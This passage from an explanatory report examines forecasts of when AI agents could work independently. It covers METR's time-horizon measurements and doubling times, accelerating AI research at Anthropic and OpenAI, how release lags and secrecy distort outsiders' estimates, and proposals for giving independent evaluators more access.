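| 40 hours, November 2026 (Todd's estimate) | 5.6 | mid-2028 | early 2030 |
| 16 hours, April 2026 (50% success) | 7.0 | spring 2028 | spring 2030 |
| 4 hours, April 2026 (80% success) | 9.0 | late 2028 | mid-2031 |

The choice of doubling time moves the date by about two years or more in every row. Measurement error can matter as much. As Lee points out, METR's 95% range for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the test and left METR with few tasks hard enough to find its upper limit. The ends of that range are 3.7 doublings apart, which is 13 months on the fast trend and 26 on the slow one.

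An agent with a 2,000-hour horizon would have an even chance of completing a year-long software project of the sort METR uses. Todd puts the longest task in METR's test at 30 hours, so the projection covers projects more than 60 times longer than anything in the test. If an agent fails through uncaught mistakes that arrive at a constant rate, a 40-hour horizon allows one such mistake in about 58 hours of work, and a 2,000-hour horizon allows one in about 2,900. The projection assumes that developers will achieve this fifty-fold improvement in reliability at the pace of earlier improvements. It doesn't show how agents would perform on tasks unlike those METR measured. An agent might migrate the accounting firm's entire product to a new database and still be unable to work out which product the firm should build next.

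### Why growth might speed up

Some forecasters expect the doubling time to shrink. If the next doubling takes 3.6 months and each one after it takes 10% less time than the one before, the 5.6 doublings take 16 months instead of 20. Any number of doublings would then fit within 36 months (3.6 divided by 0.1), so the horizon would become infinite before the end of 2029. If each doubling instead takes 10% longer than the last, the same 5.6 doublings take 26 months. We could not tell these paths apart from a few months of noisy results.

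An agent with an infinite horizon could work on a task of any length without becoming more likely to fail. Todd reports that a common reason to expect something like this is that planning and correcting mistakes are general skills, so an agent that has learned them well enough for a task of several weeks should also manage one of several months. A reader commenting on his essay objects that people don't develop this way, since a junior programmer who can deliver a major feature in a few weeks isn't automatically fit to guide a million-line project for years. Longer projects may require different skills as well as more endurance. The experiments on open-ended research give the objection some support, because the agents ran hundreds of trials competently but still dropped good ideas too early.

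Recursive self-improvement is another reason to expect faster progress. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes a loop in which each new model arrives sooner than the one before. The growth rate then depends on the level already reached, whereas in an ordinary exponential curve it is constant.

The loop will not necessarily speed up, because later improvements may be harder to find and research needs computing time for experiments as well as labour. In the spring, Todd estimated that making researchers 1.6 times as productive would make overall progress only about 1.2 times as fast. If each new model speeds up research by less than the growing difficulty slows it down, progress will slow.

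In November 2026 METR published evidence from 11 weeks of work with Anthropic's internal data. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast on its capability index since October 2025 as they had before. METR thought the true speed-up could be from 1.3 to 3 times. It was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. This is a problem for forecasts based on hardware alone, because capability growth sped up without a matching change in computing growth. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds two of METR's cautions. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, and growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look faster by comparison.

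### Forecasts in late 2026

METR's assessment led forecasters to shorten several well-known timelines within days. Some of the apparent disagreement among these timelines arises because they are for different milestones.

The AI Futures Project uses two milestones. The first, a Superhuman AI Researcher, is reached when a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers and rely on AI than employ the world's best researchers without AI. The second, Top-Expert-Dominating AI, is better than the best human experts at virtually everything and could automate all white-collar work. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. They give a 35% to 65% chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI arrives before 2028.

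They reached these dates by extending several lines at once:

- A straight-line projection of "research taste", the ability to pick experiments worth running, gives July or September 2027 for the AI researcher.
- Extending the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated gives late 2027.
- Extending Anthropic employees' own reports of how much AI speeds up their work gives mid-2028.
- The group's full model, restricted to cases in which AI had made progress 1.7 times as fast by November, gives a median of February 2027.

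The 1.7 figure is their reading of METR's findings. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given a speed-up that large less than a 4% chance, and they could not establish why the model had been wrong. When they also required the model to match a speed-up of only 1.2 times in May, its dates moved later. The model's failure is a good reason to revise it, but also to doubt the dates the revised version produces.

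The AI Futures Project has moved its dates in both directions before. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's earlier model had. A few months after that, in the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo brought his median for that milestone forward from late 2029 to mid-2028. The forecasters were looking at much the same charts each time, but they changed their assumptions as new models appeared.

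Paul Christiano, who led AI safety at the US government's main AI agency until 2026, put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if development does not slow. He gave this estimate in an interview quoted in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026), and by superintelligence he means systems much better than people at almost everything. He changed his mind because of AI's results in mathematics and computer science research and the evidence from METR and Anthropic on the pace of progress. *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano, 2026), the introduction to his November lectures, says he expects much faster gains within a year or two, as AI begins to automate AI research the way it has mathematics. His forecast thus assumes that the trend will change and that AI research will follow mathematics,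 a field where computers can check the answers.

In September 2026, Shane Legg was still comfortable with a 50% chance of "minimal AGI" (artificial general intelligence) by 2028, according to CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports*. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"* reports that he defines this as an agent that can do the mental tasks most people typically do. A system would qualify if it passed a broad set of such tasks, and if teams of people with full access to its workings could find no weak points after months of searching. He expects full AGI, which would match exceptional achievements such as new scientific theories, three to six years after minimal AGI.

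Todd's forecast shows most clearly how much the choice of trend matters. In the spring of 2026, he expected "something like AGI" and an intelligence explosion in three to four years (2029 to 2030) if existing trends continued, and in one to two years (2027 to 2028) if they accelerated. At the time, he thought the apparent acceleration was most likely either chance or the result of one unusually large training run. Chance has since become a weaker explanation, because METR's steeper trend line also fits three later models that Anthropic had not released.

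Agreement among these people is weaker evidence than it looks, because Christiano and the AI Futures Project both relied on METR's assessment of a single company. Others who take the same evidence seriously are more cautious. Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at a little under 50%, and warns that small differences in how fast progress accelerates can change the dates dramatically. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, Alexander defines AGI as AI that can do 90% of knowledge jobs, and gives it a 25% chance by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He bases the early dates partly on METR's chart. His later dates allow for a shortage of computing power from about 2028, for abilities that prove hardest to improve near the top of the human range, and for the possibility that he is "fundamentally wrong about everything".

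### Where the curve might bend

Every exponential trend in the physical world ends. Growth usually slows as it nears a limit, tracing an S-shaped curve called a sigmoid. In an epidemic, cases multiply until few people are left to infect. Air speed records rose as jets and then ramjets replaced propellers, but stopped at about 3,500 kilometres an hour because nobody wanted to pay for anything faster.

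Knowing this does not help much with timing. In the simplest sigmoid, the growth rate falls in proportion to the share of the ceiling already reached. At 10% of the ceiling, the growth rate is only 10% lower than at the start, although only about three doublings remain. With error ranges as wide as METR's, nobody would notice the slowdown until most of those doublings were over.

Alexander replies that anyone who predicts a slowdown must say when it will come and why. He collects cases in which forecasters expected a trend to change too early. United Nations demographers repeatedly predicted that falling birth rates would soon level off, and energy forecasters did the same with the growth of solar power. In early 2026, a team from Wharton, the business school, fitted curves to METR's chart and predicted that progress would slow, but the next model landed above their curve. These cases show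 that it is hard to predict when a trend will change, but Alexander chose them because the trends continued. Someone who projected Spain's economic growth forward from before the 2008 financial crisis would have badly overestimated growth over the following decade.

Alexander proposes Lindy's law for people who don't claim to understand what drives a trend. This rule of thumb says that a process will probably last about as long again as it already has. He dates the present era of AI to 2019, so it was seven years old in 2026. Under the version he uses, the chance that the trend lasts at least another *x* years is 7/(7 + *x*), which gives it a 22% chance of ending within two years and an even chance of lasting at least another seven.

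Under Lindy's law, the seven-month doubling time, which goes back to 2019, has about a 68% chance of lasting the 40 months that the slow projection requires. The faster growth began only in early 2024, so it has about a 63% chance of lasting the 20 months that the fast projection requires. Each trend therefore has roughly a one-in-three chance of breaking too soon. Lindy's law concerns only how long a trend keeps its shape, so the break could be an acceleration or a slowdown.

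A specific account of the limits on progress would be more useful than this rule. The obvious candidates are chips, electricity and money. METR saw no obstacle in computing, data or methods that would prevent further progress at Anthropic over the next 12 months, but it had little confidence in this conclusion and had changed its mind about possible obstacles several times during the assessment. METR's assessment supports a forecast for 2027 better than one for 2030.

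Some critics doubt that the rising line measures independence at all, and asking them to date the slowdown does not answer that doubt. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* points out that someone who studied speech recognition scores in 2013 might have predicted those for 2015, but would have had no warning that reading comprehension would take off after 2016. METR's horizon combines tasks of many lengths, but they are all software tasks. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* draws on METR's own list of how these tasks differ from ordinary work: a program can grade all of them, none requires dealing with other agents, and very few penalize a mistake severely. Marcus adds that much of the recent gain probably came from tools such as code interpreters and control software, in which case the chart is poor evidence that more computing power alone will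 extend the trend. But the source of a gain matters to a forecast of what agents will be able to do only if developers are about to exhaust that source.

A difference between tests and ordinary work need not delay independence for long. Naam compares horizons inferred from capability indexes with figures from OpenAI's own research, both at 80% success, and finds that the inferred horizons are 33 times as long. If that ratio stayed fixed, it would delay independence by five doublings, or about 18 months at the faster pace. But Naam argues that the gap is widening, which would keep pushing the date back. The delay could be longer still for work such as choosing a research direction, where nobody has yet measured a doubling time to extrapolate from.

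## The case that the pace cannot be judged well from outside

Nobody has measured such a doubling time, partly because the most advanced research agents work inside a few companies, which keep most of the data private. Because of this secrecy, people who hold the third view don't predict a date. They argue that the public evidence arrives too late and leaves out too much to support confidence in either the claim that independent AI is decades away or a forecast for 2027.

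ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who wrote that outside observers and policymakers struggle to get a strong sense of how fast progress is accelerating because most research happens inside the leading companies. Everyday use of AI doesn't help people judge the pace much either. According to Transformer's *The unseen acceleration* (2025), OpenAI was finding that improvements to its models hardly mattered to the average ChatGPT user, because the existing models already answered that user's questions well enough. The largest gains that year were in coding agents, which most people never use. Hyperdimensional compares the public to a bystander who watches one sports car pass at 200 miles per hour and another at 300, and notices little difference.

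Secrecy weakens claims about what AI can't do more than claims about what it can. When outsiders see a public model finish a task, they know AI can do it, whatever companies keep secret. Public tests therefore establish a minimum for what AI can do, but not a maximum. The Princeton experiment showed that agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 were poor at open-ended research, but it could not show how Anthropic's internal models would have done. The forecasters who brought their dates forward in November have a different problem, because they relied on METR's assessment of Anthropic, and the public can't see most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

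### What developers keep private

During that assessment, METR learned of three recent models that Anthropic had not released. The Indian Express reports that their training finished in July, August to September, and September to October 2026. Including the newest models raised the estimated speed-up in Anthropic's progress from 1.7 to 1.9 times. That change is small compared with the statistical uncertainty, which runs from 1.5 to 2.8 times, but leaving out internal models altogether can change the conclusion. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz grants that someone who looked only at public models could see a single jump when Claude Mythos appeared and an otherwise unchanged rate. That reading would lead to a very different forecast for 2028 than a lasting acceleration would.

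Developers also don't disclose how they train each model or how much computation they use. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists compute and training information among the things the company considers commercially sensitive. Without this information, an outsider who sees a better model cannot tell whether the company found a better method or spent more money. The difference matters for forecasting because a better method carries over to the next model, while a company can't keep multiplying its budget forever. METR could rule out faster growth in training computation as the cause of Anthropic's acceleration only because it had seen the figures.

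Failed training runs are even harder to see. If a company tries five approaches and releases only the model that worked, outsiders see steady success and underestimate the effort behind each step. A rising failure rate would be an early sign of a slowdown, but outsiders would find out only when releases became rarer. Even then, they might mistake the reason for the gap. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because of how the model handled permissions, but someone who saw only the lack of a new model might have concluded that research had stalled.

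Announced slowdowns can mislead in the same way. On 7 August 2026, after early evidence that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities, OpenAI restricted work on it to more secure computing environments. OpenAI reports that in the following week, the chips assigned to reinforcement learning on models of that class fell by a further 59.2%. Researchers moved much of the work to other models, whose allocation rose by 17.2%. This offset about 85% of the fall, so total computing for reinforcement learning hardly changed.

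Commercial motives can lead a company to overstate or understate its speed. Fast progress attracts investors, and Anthropic was preparing a share offering that could be the biggest ever, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. But evidence of rapid acceleration also invites regulation and, at Anthropic, can cross a threshold in the company's own safety policy. The clearest known distortion was an understatement. In its August 2026 risk report, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast. METR compared the public report with a private version and other internal data, and concluded that the public one "overall understates" the acceleration, though it did not accuse the company of doing so deliberately. The report was also less useful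 because it covered events only up to 15 July, as Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

### How a release lag distorts the trend

Suppose that the time horizon of a developer's best model doubles every 3.6 months, the faster of the two rates used earlier, and that the company releases each model four months after finishing it. Outsiders are then 4 ÷ 3.6, or about 1.1, doublings behind, which is a factor of roughly 2.2. When the best public model has a 40-hour horizon, the best internal one has a horizon of almost 90 hours.

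If the lag stays at four months, outsiders still measure the right growth rate, because their whole chart is four months late, but a changing lag distorts the rate. If the lag grows from two months to six over a year, outsiders start the year seeing the state of the art from two months earlier and end it seeing the state of the art from six months earlier. In 12 months they have seen only eight months of progress, which is 2.2 doublings instead of 3.3. They calculate a doubling time of about 5.4 months and miss a third of the doublings.

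| Lag at start and end of the year | Months of progress outsiders see | Doublings they see | Doubling time they measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months, 4 months | 12 | 3.3 | 3.6 months |
| 2 months, 6 months | 8 | 2.2 | 5.4 months |
| 6 months, 2 months | 16 | 4.4 | 2.7 months |

A shrinking lag can mislead in the opposite direction. If competition pushes a company to release models sooner, the public chart will show an acceleration that did not happen inside the company.

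These errors carry over into forecasts. Going from a 40-hour horizon to a working year of 2,000 hours takes 5.6 doublings. An outsider who had measured 5.4 months per doubling would expect to wait about 30 months. Inside the company, where models were already six months ahead and their horizon was still doubling every 3.6 months, the wait would be about 14 months. The outsider's forecast would be more than a year too late, even with correct arithmetic.

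It is unknown how the lag between the end of training and release has changed. The first of Anthropic's three models finished training in July and was still unreleased on 5 November, so its lag was at least three months. New safety reviews could lengthen the lag. But one case doesn't show a trend, and nobody can distinguish a growing lag from slower progress using release dates alone.

### What outsiders can measure instead

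Chips and data centres are difficult to hide, so outsiders can count them to estimate the most computing the whole industry could use. But the count does not show how a company divides its chips between training, experiments and customers, or how efficiently it uses them. Hyperdimensional cites an estimate by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that human-led research was making training about four times as efficient each year. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computation used to train leading models was growing four- to fivefold a year. Together, these would multiply effective training computation, which accounts for efficiency, by 16 to 20 each year, and someone counting only computation would see about half of the doublings. Chip counts would also have missed Anthropic's recent acceleration, if METR is right about its cause.

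Revenue is useful evidence about adoption but poor evidence about the pace of research, because it measures what customers will pay for. It can grow for years as firms start using abilities that models already have, the slow diffusion that Narayanan and Kapoor describe. A model used only inside a company earns nothing directly, however good it is. And if most ChatGPT users barely notice a better model, models can improve a lot without much effect on sales.

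Employees know far more than outsiders, but their estimates are unreliable. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic staff said the latest internal model made them around 12 times as productive. A few months earlier, they had reported about half that with Claude Mythos 5. According to Infobae, METR treated these answers as very weak evidence because people had put little effort into them and because one person's faster work doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. The amount of code employees produce is also an unreliable measure. In an online discussion of an analysis by Thomas Kwa of METR, one commenter said they could test more product ideas than before but found good ones about as often.

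System cards, the reports that developers publish on a model's abilities and safety tests, are often the only public source of internal results. Developers choose which tests to include and usually don't publish the card until they release the model. Sometimes they publish it later or not at all. In May 2025, Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* criticized Google for releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing its safety results, and OpenAI for publishing no card for GPT-4.1. Anthropic's cards have since become more useful for judging pace. The one for Claude Haiku 5.5 included the 1.7 figure that METR later raised.

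Mowshowitz uses these cards to argue that the third view is too pessimistic. Staff at the companies had been warning for months that progress was accelerating, and six weeks before METR's findings the card for Claude Opus 5.5 had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. An attentive reader could have expected the result, but METR's own team did not, and Ryan Greenblatt, another researcher who follows the question, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. So the public record did indicate a speed-up, and some experts discounted it too heavily. The record was much less useful for judging the size of the speed-up, which even METR could estimate only roughly from the internal data.

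Independent tests of public models prevent developers from choosing their own scores, but a model may do more inside the company than an outside tester can get from it. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz quotes, estimates the difference in computing power at something like 10,000 times. Outside evidence is most convincing for models that have been public for months, because many people have tried to make them do impressive things.

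### The review of Anthropic's February risk report

A developer can make a confident claim with little evidence to support it. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models carried a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May, concluded that the company had not adequately supported this claim.

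Anthropic's models had reached the top of most of the company's autonomy tests, so those tests could no longer rule much out. The company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as below 50%. An employee who thought the chance was 1% and another who thought it was 45% would have given the same answer, so even a unanimous result could not have shown that the risk was very low.

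Five of the 16 participants at first gave a different answer. Anthropic contacted them and then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. It explained that the five had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more doubtful about the model on reflection. But one of them had never directly answered the question, and METR objected that Anthropic had counted this missing response as a no. METR had no reason to think the company had pressed anyone hard, though it saw only summaries of the conversations. But it pointed out that the result could be biased by contacting only the people whose answers implied more risk, and by the survey's wording, which asked about abilities "that we don't expect to see".

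METR also found a gap in Anthropic's argument that the risk was low because the model could not fully automate research. Progress might still become far faster if agents took over all the engineering, experiments and analysis while people kept choosing the direction. METR's findings at Anthropic in the autumn support this objection, because progress there had sped up while researchers still used AI mainly as an assistant.

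METR nevertheless agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, relying heavily on outside evidence. Its own tests supported this, and the public had used the model for months without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field of science. That is good reason to trust the conclusion, but the evidence took months to accumulate. METR began the review on 6 March and published it on 8 May. By then Anthropic had announced a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, which the review did not cover. Public use also cannot provide evidence about a model that the company has never released.

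METR recommended a larger survey with more neutral wording and an answer option for chances below 1%. It also suggested that Anthropic track how efficient its training methods are becoming and how much it spends on each input to research. These figures could change well before employees start to think a model could replace a colleague.

### Proposals for showing outsiders more

OpenAI wants governments to make this kind of tracking compulsory. In its September 2026 account of its own research, the company wrote that it and its competitors should have to report publicly on their progress towards recursive self-improvement. In *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, Kahn (2026) reports that the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for mandatory safety rules at about the same time. Some of OpenAI's figures show what such reports might contain. In mid-August its research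 organisation used 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. Agents were doing more of every kind of research work than in January, but high-level planning was still a tiny share of what they wrote. If every large developer published the share for high-level planning each quarter, outsiders could watch for growth in a kind of work that agents have done badly in public experiments.

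Such numbers are easy to misread. OpenAI's researchers ran a record number of experiments per person in August, but the company also had much more computing power than the year before. As agents take over the easy parts of research, the remaining parts will increasingly limit the pace, so a steep rise in code or experiments may bring only a small rise in progress. Requiring companies to report these numbers also gives them a reason to choose flattering definitions, or to avoid measuring things they would rather not disclose. Regulators could set the definitions, but they would have to revise them often because researchers' tools change so quickly. OpenAI's own figures already miss some agent use for this reason.

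METR would like outsiders to do more of the measuring. In March 2025 it asked the US government to measure how far the leading American developers had automated their research. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, METR's October 2026 proposal for informing the public calls for developers to allow private staff interviews and prompt publication, and to be open about redactions and limits on access. Private interviews would avoid one weakness of the February survey, in which the company itself questioned the employees who disagreed.

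Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can along with their verdicts, so that readers can reach their own conclusions and spot evaluators who are incompetent or too friendly to the company. She accepts that evaluators will have to leave some things out, and says that METR withheld its prompts and code even from a report she considers fairly open. The most radical version of this idea is a plan by the AI Futures Project, which Cotra discusses in *Total research transparency would be nice*. Under the plan, the United States and China would agree to let everyone see roughly whatever any AI researcher could see. That would remove the release lag, but it depends on a treaty that would be hard to negotiate.

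Since October 2026, Anthropic has given six outside evaluators from METR office space, company hardware and access to internal systems similar to that of its own risk assessment teams. Anthropic cannot veto their findings on risks and incidents. It can require redactions in narrow categories, and METR can publicly object to these without revealing what the company removed. These terms are better than those of the 11-week assessment, under which Anthropic could redact anything. Customer data, legally privileged material and the design of the models remain off limits. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, the company fears leaks of its model designs because evaluators may also work for its competitors. Anthropic compares the arrangement to regulators placing examiners inside large banks, but admits that the parallel is imperfect.

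Unlike a bank, however, Anthropic can send its examiners away. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is not a meaningful check because it has too few staff, no authority that Anthropic can't withdraw, and too many friendships with people at AI companies. The charge about friendships is weaker than the other two, because METR doesn't accept payment for its evaluations and has twice publicly criticised Anthropic's account of automated research. Hiring is a serious limit. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, but its chief executive, Beth Barnes, has said that it still struggles to find enough researchers, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*.

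Commercial firms could supply more people, but they would be somewhat less independent. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic will pay the consultancy Accenture to evaluate it, although the two already run a joint business group. Leading developers have also signed an accord at the White House promising to work with independent auditors, but they still largely decide what those auditors see.

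Laws could make outsiders' access less dependent on companies' goodwill. California has an AI safety law, SB 53. Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, complained that the company had added a "frontier compliance framework" alongside its main safety policy, and that this framework contained nothing binding about the internal use of models, which is where outsiders know least. Amodei responded by listing points in the company's favour, including SB 53. The state's role is also uncertain, because a draft bill that Anthropic shared with Congress would replace significant parts of state law with federal rules, as Mowshowitz explains in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.

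### The risk of helping rivals

Developers reply that disclosure could make the race faster. McCandlish accepts that Anthropic's redactions make METR's work harder to check. He says that publishing exactly what drives the acceleration would be commercially sensitive and would risk "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", which would increase the dangers METR worries about. The second reason would apply even to a company with no interest in profit. In *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025), METR accepts that openness can conflict with security. It asks companies to protect whistleblowers and to disclose their safety policies and any dangerous abilities they find, without sharing everything about their models.

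The argument is much stronger for methods than for measurements. A rival could copy Anthropic's way of making training more efficient if it learned how that was done, but learning only that progress was 1.9 times as fast would give it nothing to copy. Some help to rivals is also desirable. Cotra reports that competitors learn about one another's safety work mainly through publications, because legal and social barriers make it hard to share details privately.

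A developer could also publish the month each model finished training, along with its score on an agreed index. Outsiders could then chart progress by when models were trained instead of when they were released. Competitors would learn how far ahead the company was, which might spur them on, but they would get no method to copy.

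## How long a task AI agents can finish alone in tests

Outsiders can test a model themselves once it is public, and METR's time horizon is the best-known result of such testing. According to The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026), techno-optimists use METR's chart of time horizons to claim that general AI is close, while people worried about safety treat it as evidence that catastrophe is coming. Sydney Von Arx, a METR staff member quoted by Thompson, said that people were "reading too much into the graph" in a number of ways. How much the chart shows about independence depends on how METR produces each point.

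### How METR measures a time horizon

METR starts with a collection of tasks and uses software to score every attempt. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) used 170 tasks, which take people from one second to 30 hours. Identifying which of four files is a shell script, a list of commands for a computer to run, takes a person about 3 seconds. Finding and fixing a fault in the input files of a molecular simulation takes 9 minutes. Working out from examples how to convert data from one format to another, and writing a program to do it, takes 56 minutes. One eight-hour task is to make a program that tests trading strategies run 30 times faster.

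METR then pays skilled people to do the tasks and times them. They work in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity and have about five years' experience on average. For the 2025 paper, they made more than 800 attempts, which took 2,529 hours. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives less weight to one very slow person than an ordinary average would. If one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. The researchers had to estimate the time for 21 tasks.

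According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, staff first adjust each agent's control software on a small set of practice tasks. The agent then makes six separate attempts at each task in the main set, with limits on time and on how much text it can produce. For tasks that give a graded score instead of a pass or fail, METR sets a pass mark based on what people achieved.

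Finally, METR fits a logistic curve to the results. This is an S-shaped line that falls from nearly 100% success on very short tasks towards zero on very long ones. Its formula is

*p* = σ(β × (log *h* − log *t*)), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*))

Here *p* is the agent's predicted chance of success and *t* is the time the task takes a person. Fitting the curve to the agent's results gives *h*, the 50% horizon, and β, which sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the expression in brackets is zero and *p* is exactly one half. The 80% horizon is the task length at which *p* is 0.8. Because the formula uses logarithms, going from a one-hour task to a two-hour task reduces the agent's odds of success by the same factor as going from 10 hours to 20.

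A 12-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about 12 hours, not to how long an agent can run. METR says that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR would count a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as one-hour tasks, not as a single long one, because a thousand people could share the work. A typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each fix exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried.

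### The odds on a 40-hour task

METR estimates that Claude Opus 4.6 has a 50% chance of finishing a task that would take a skilled person about 12 hours, and an 80% chance if the task would take about 70 minutes. These two figures determine the whole curve, in which the odds of success are (12 hours ÷ task length)^β. An 80% chance means odds of 4 to 1, so (720 ÷ 70)^β must equal 4, which makes β about 0.59. For a task that would take a full 40-hour working week, the odds are (12 ÷ 40)^0.59, or roughly 0.49 to 1, which is a 33% chance of success.

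Opus 4.6 does better on long tasks than one might expect from its 12-hour horizon. An agent with the same horizon, whose only weakness was making mistakes at a constant rate and never catching them, would do far worse on long tasks, though it would do better on short ones.

| Human time for the task | METR's curve for Opus 4.6 | Constant rate of mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 81% | 94% |
| 8 hours | 56% | 63% |
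| 12 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 40 hours | 33% | 10% |
| 160 hours | 18% | 0.01% |

If agents made mistakes at a constant rate, the 50% horizon would be about three times the 80% horizon. The real gap is wider, as *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) points out. Kwa and colleagues found that the 50% horizon was four to six times the 80% horizon, and for Opus 4.6 it is about ten times. This is probably because tasks of the same length vary widely in difficulty for an agent. For example, METR tested GPT-5 on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, a range that includes its 50% horizon. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

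The one-in-three chance therefore mostly means that Opus 4.6 could do some week-long tasks and not others. Retrying a failed task would often produce the same failure. Anyone who wants to leave an agent alone would need to know in advance whether it can do the task.

The figure is also uncertain. If β stays the same, METR's range of 5 to 66 hours for the 50% horizon implies a 22% to 57% chance of finishing a 40-hour task. The curve can also easily mislead for long tasks. By the same arithmetic, Claude Mythos Preview's horizons of 16 hours at 50% and 4 hours at 80% in Naam's chart give it a 29% chance on a 40-hour task, slightly lower than the older model's chance, even though it clearly outperformed that model.

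### From seven months to 3.6

Kwa and colleagues tested 12 leading models released between 2019 and 2025. GPT-2, the oldest, had a 50% horizon of 2 seconds, and OpenAI's o3 reached 110 minutes. The horizon doubled about every seven months (207 days, with a 95% range of 166 to 240). When METR described the result for general readers in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), it was fairly confident only that the horizon doubled every 3 to 12 months.

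In January 2026 METR published a revised set of 228 tasks, in which the number that would take people at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31. For models released since 2023, the doubling time was 131 days, or about 4.3 months. Part of the drop from the original seven months comes from leaving out the slower early years, since the old tasks also gave a shorter doubling time, 165 days, for the period since 2023. The other 34 days came from the change of tasks. On the new set, the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57% while GPT-5's rose by 55%, which made the trend steeper even though the models had not changed. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty.

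The larger task set was adequate for only a few months. When METR tested Claude Mythos Preview in the spring, it estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours, with a 95% range of 8.5 to 55 hours. Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* describes the excitement this caused on social media, where at least one person asked whether AI was "taking off". METR warned on its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had, so a model twice as good as Mythos might have scored about the same.

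METR's update of 20 November 2026 dealt with this by adding much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts the doubling time at 3.6 months and the best agents' time horizon close to a human working week. That horizon is near Todd's estimate of 30 to 40 hours, and the pace of about 3.3 doublings a year is towards the top of the range METR gave in 2025. The update covers only public models, and its full title includes the warning that these abilities "are getting harder to measure".

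### Designing tests and judging arguments

Software can't check the answers to some of the new tasks. In one, a model designs a new evaluation of AI systems, and METR's researchers score the design. Designing an evaluation resembles choosing a research direction much more than debugging does, because the designer has to decide which ability is worth measuring and how a test of it might go wrong. In another, the model scores philosophical arguments, and METR compares its performance with people's.

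Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage by MIT Technology Review, reports that models were worse than people at scoring the arguments and that METR's staff did not consider any AI-designed evaluation useful. Yet METR itself grades newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Both can be true only if a design could clear METR's bar without being one the researchers would use. METR's grade is the better guide because it comes from the people who did the scoring and separates newer models from older ones.

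In the Princeton experiment, agents were poor at deciding what to pursue. METR's grades suggest that this kind of judgement is improving, at least on a task small enough for a researcher to review. They don't show how quickly, because two grades a year apart aren't enough to calculate a doubling time, and nobody knows how much harder it is to get from borderline to good. Matt Putz, who worked on the update, expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. An expert has to read each attempt, so METR can collect only a few grades. Sayash Kapoor told MIT Technology Review that the creative tasks were a welcome change and that the models' weakness on them did not surprise him.

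### Tidy tasks and unusual testers

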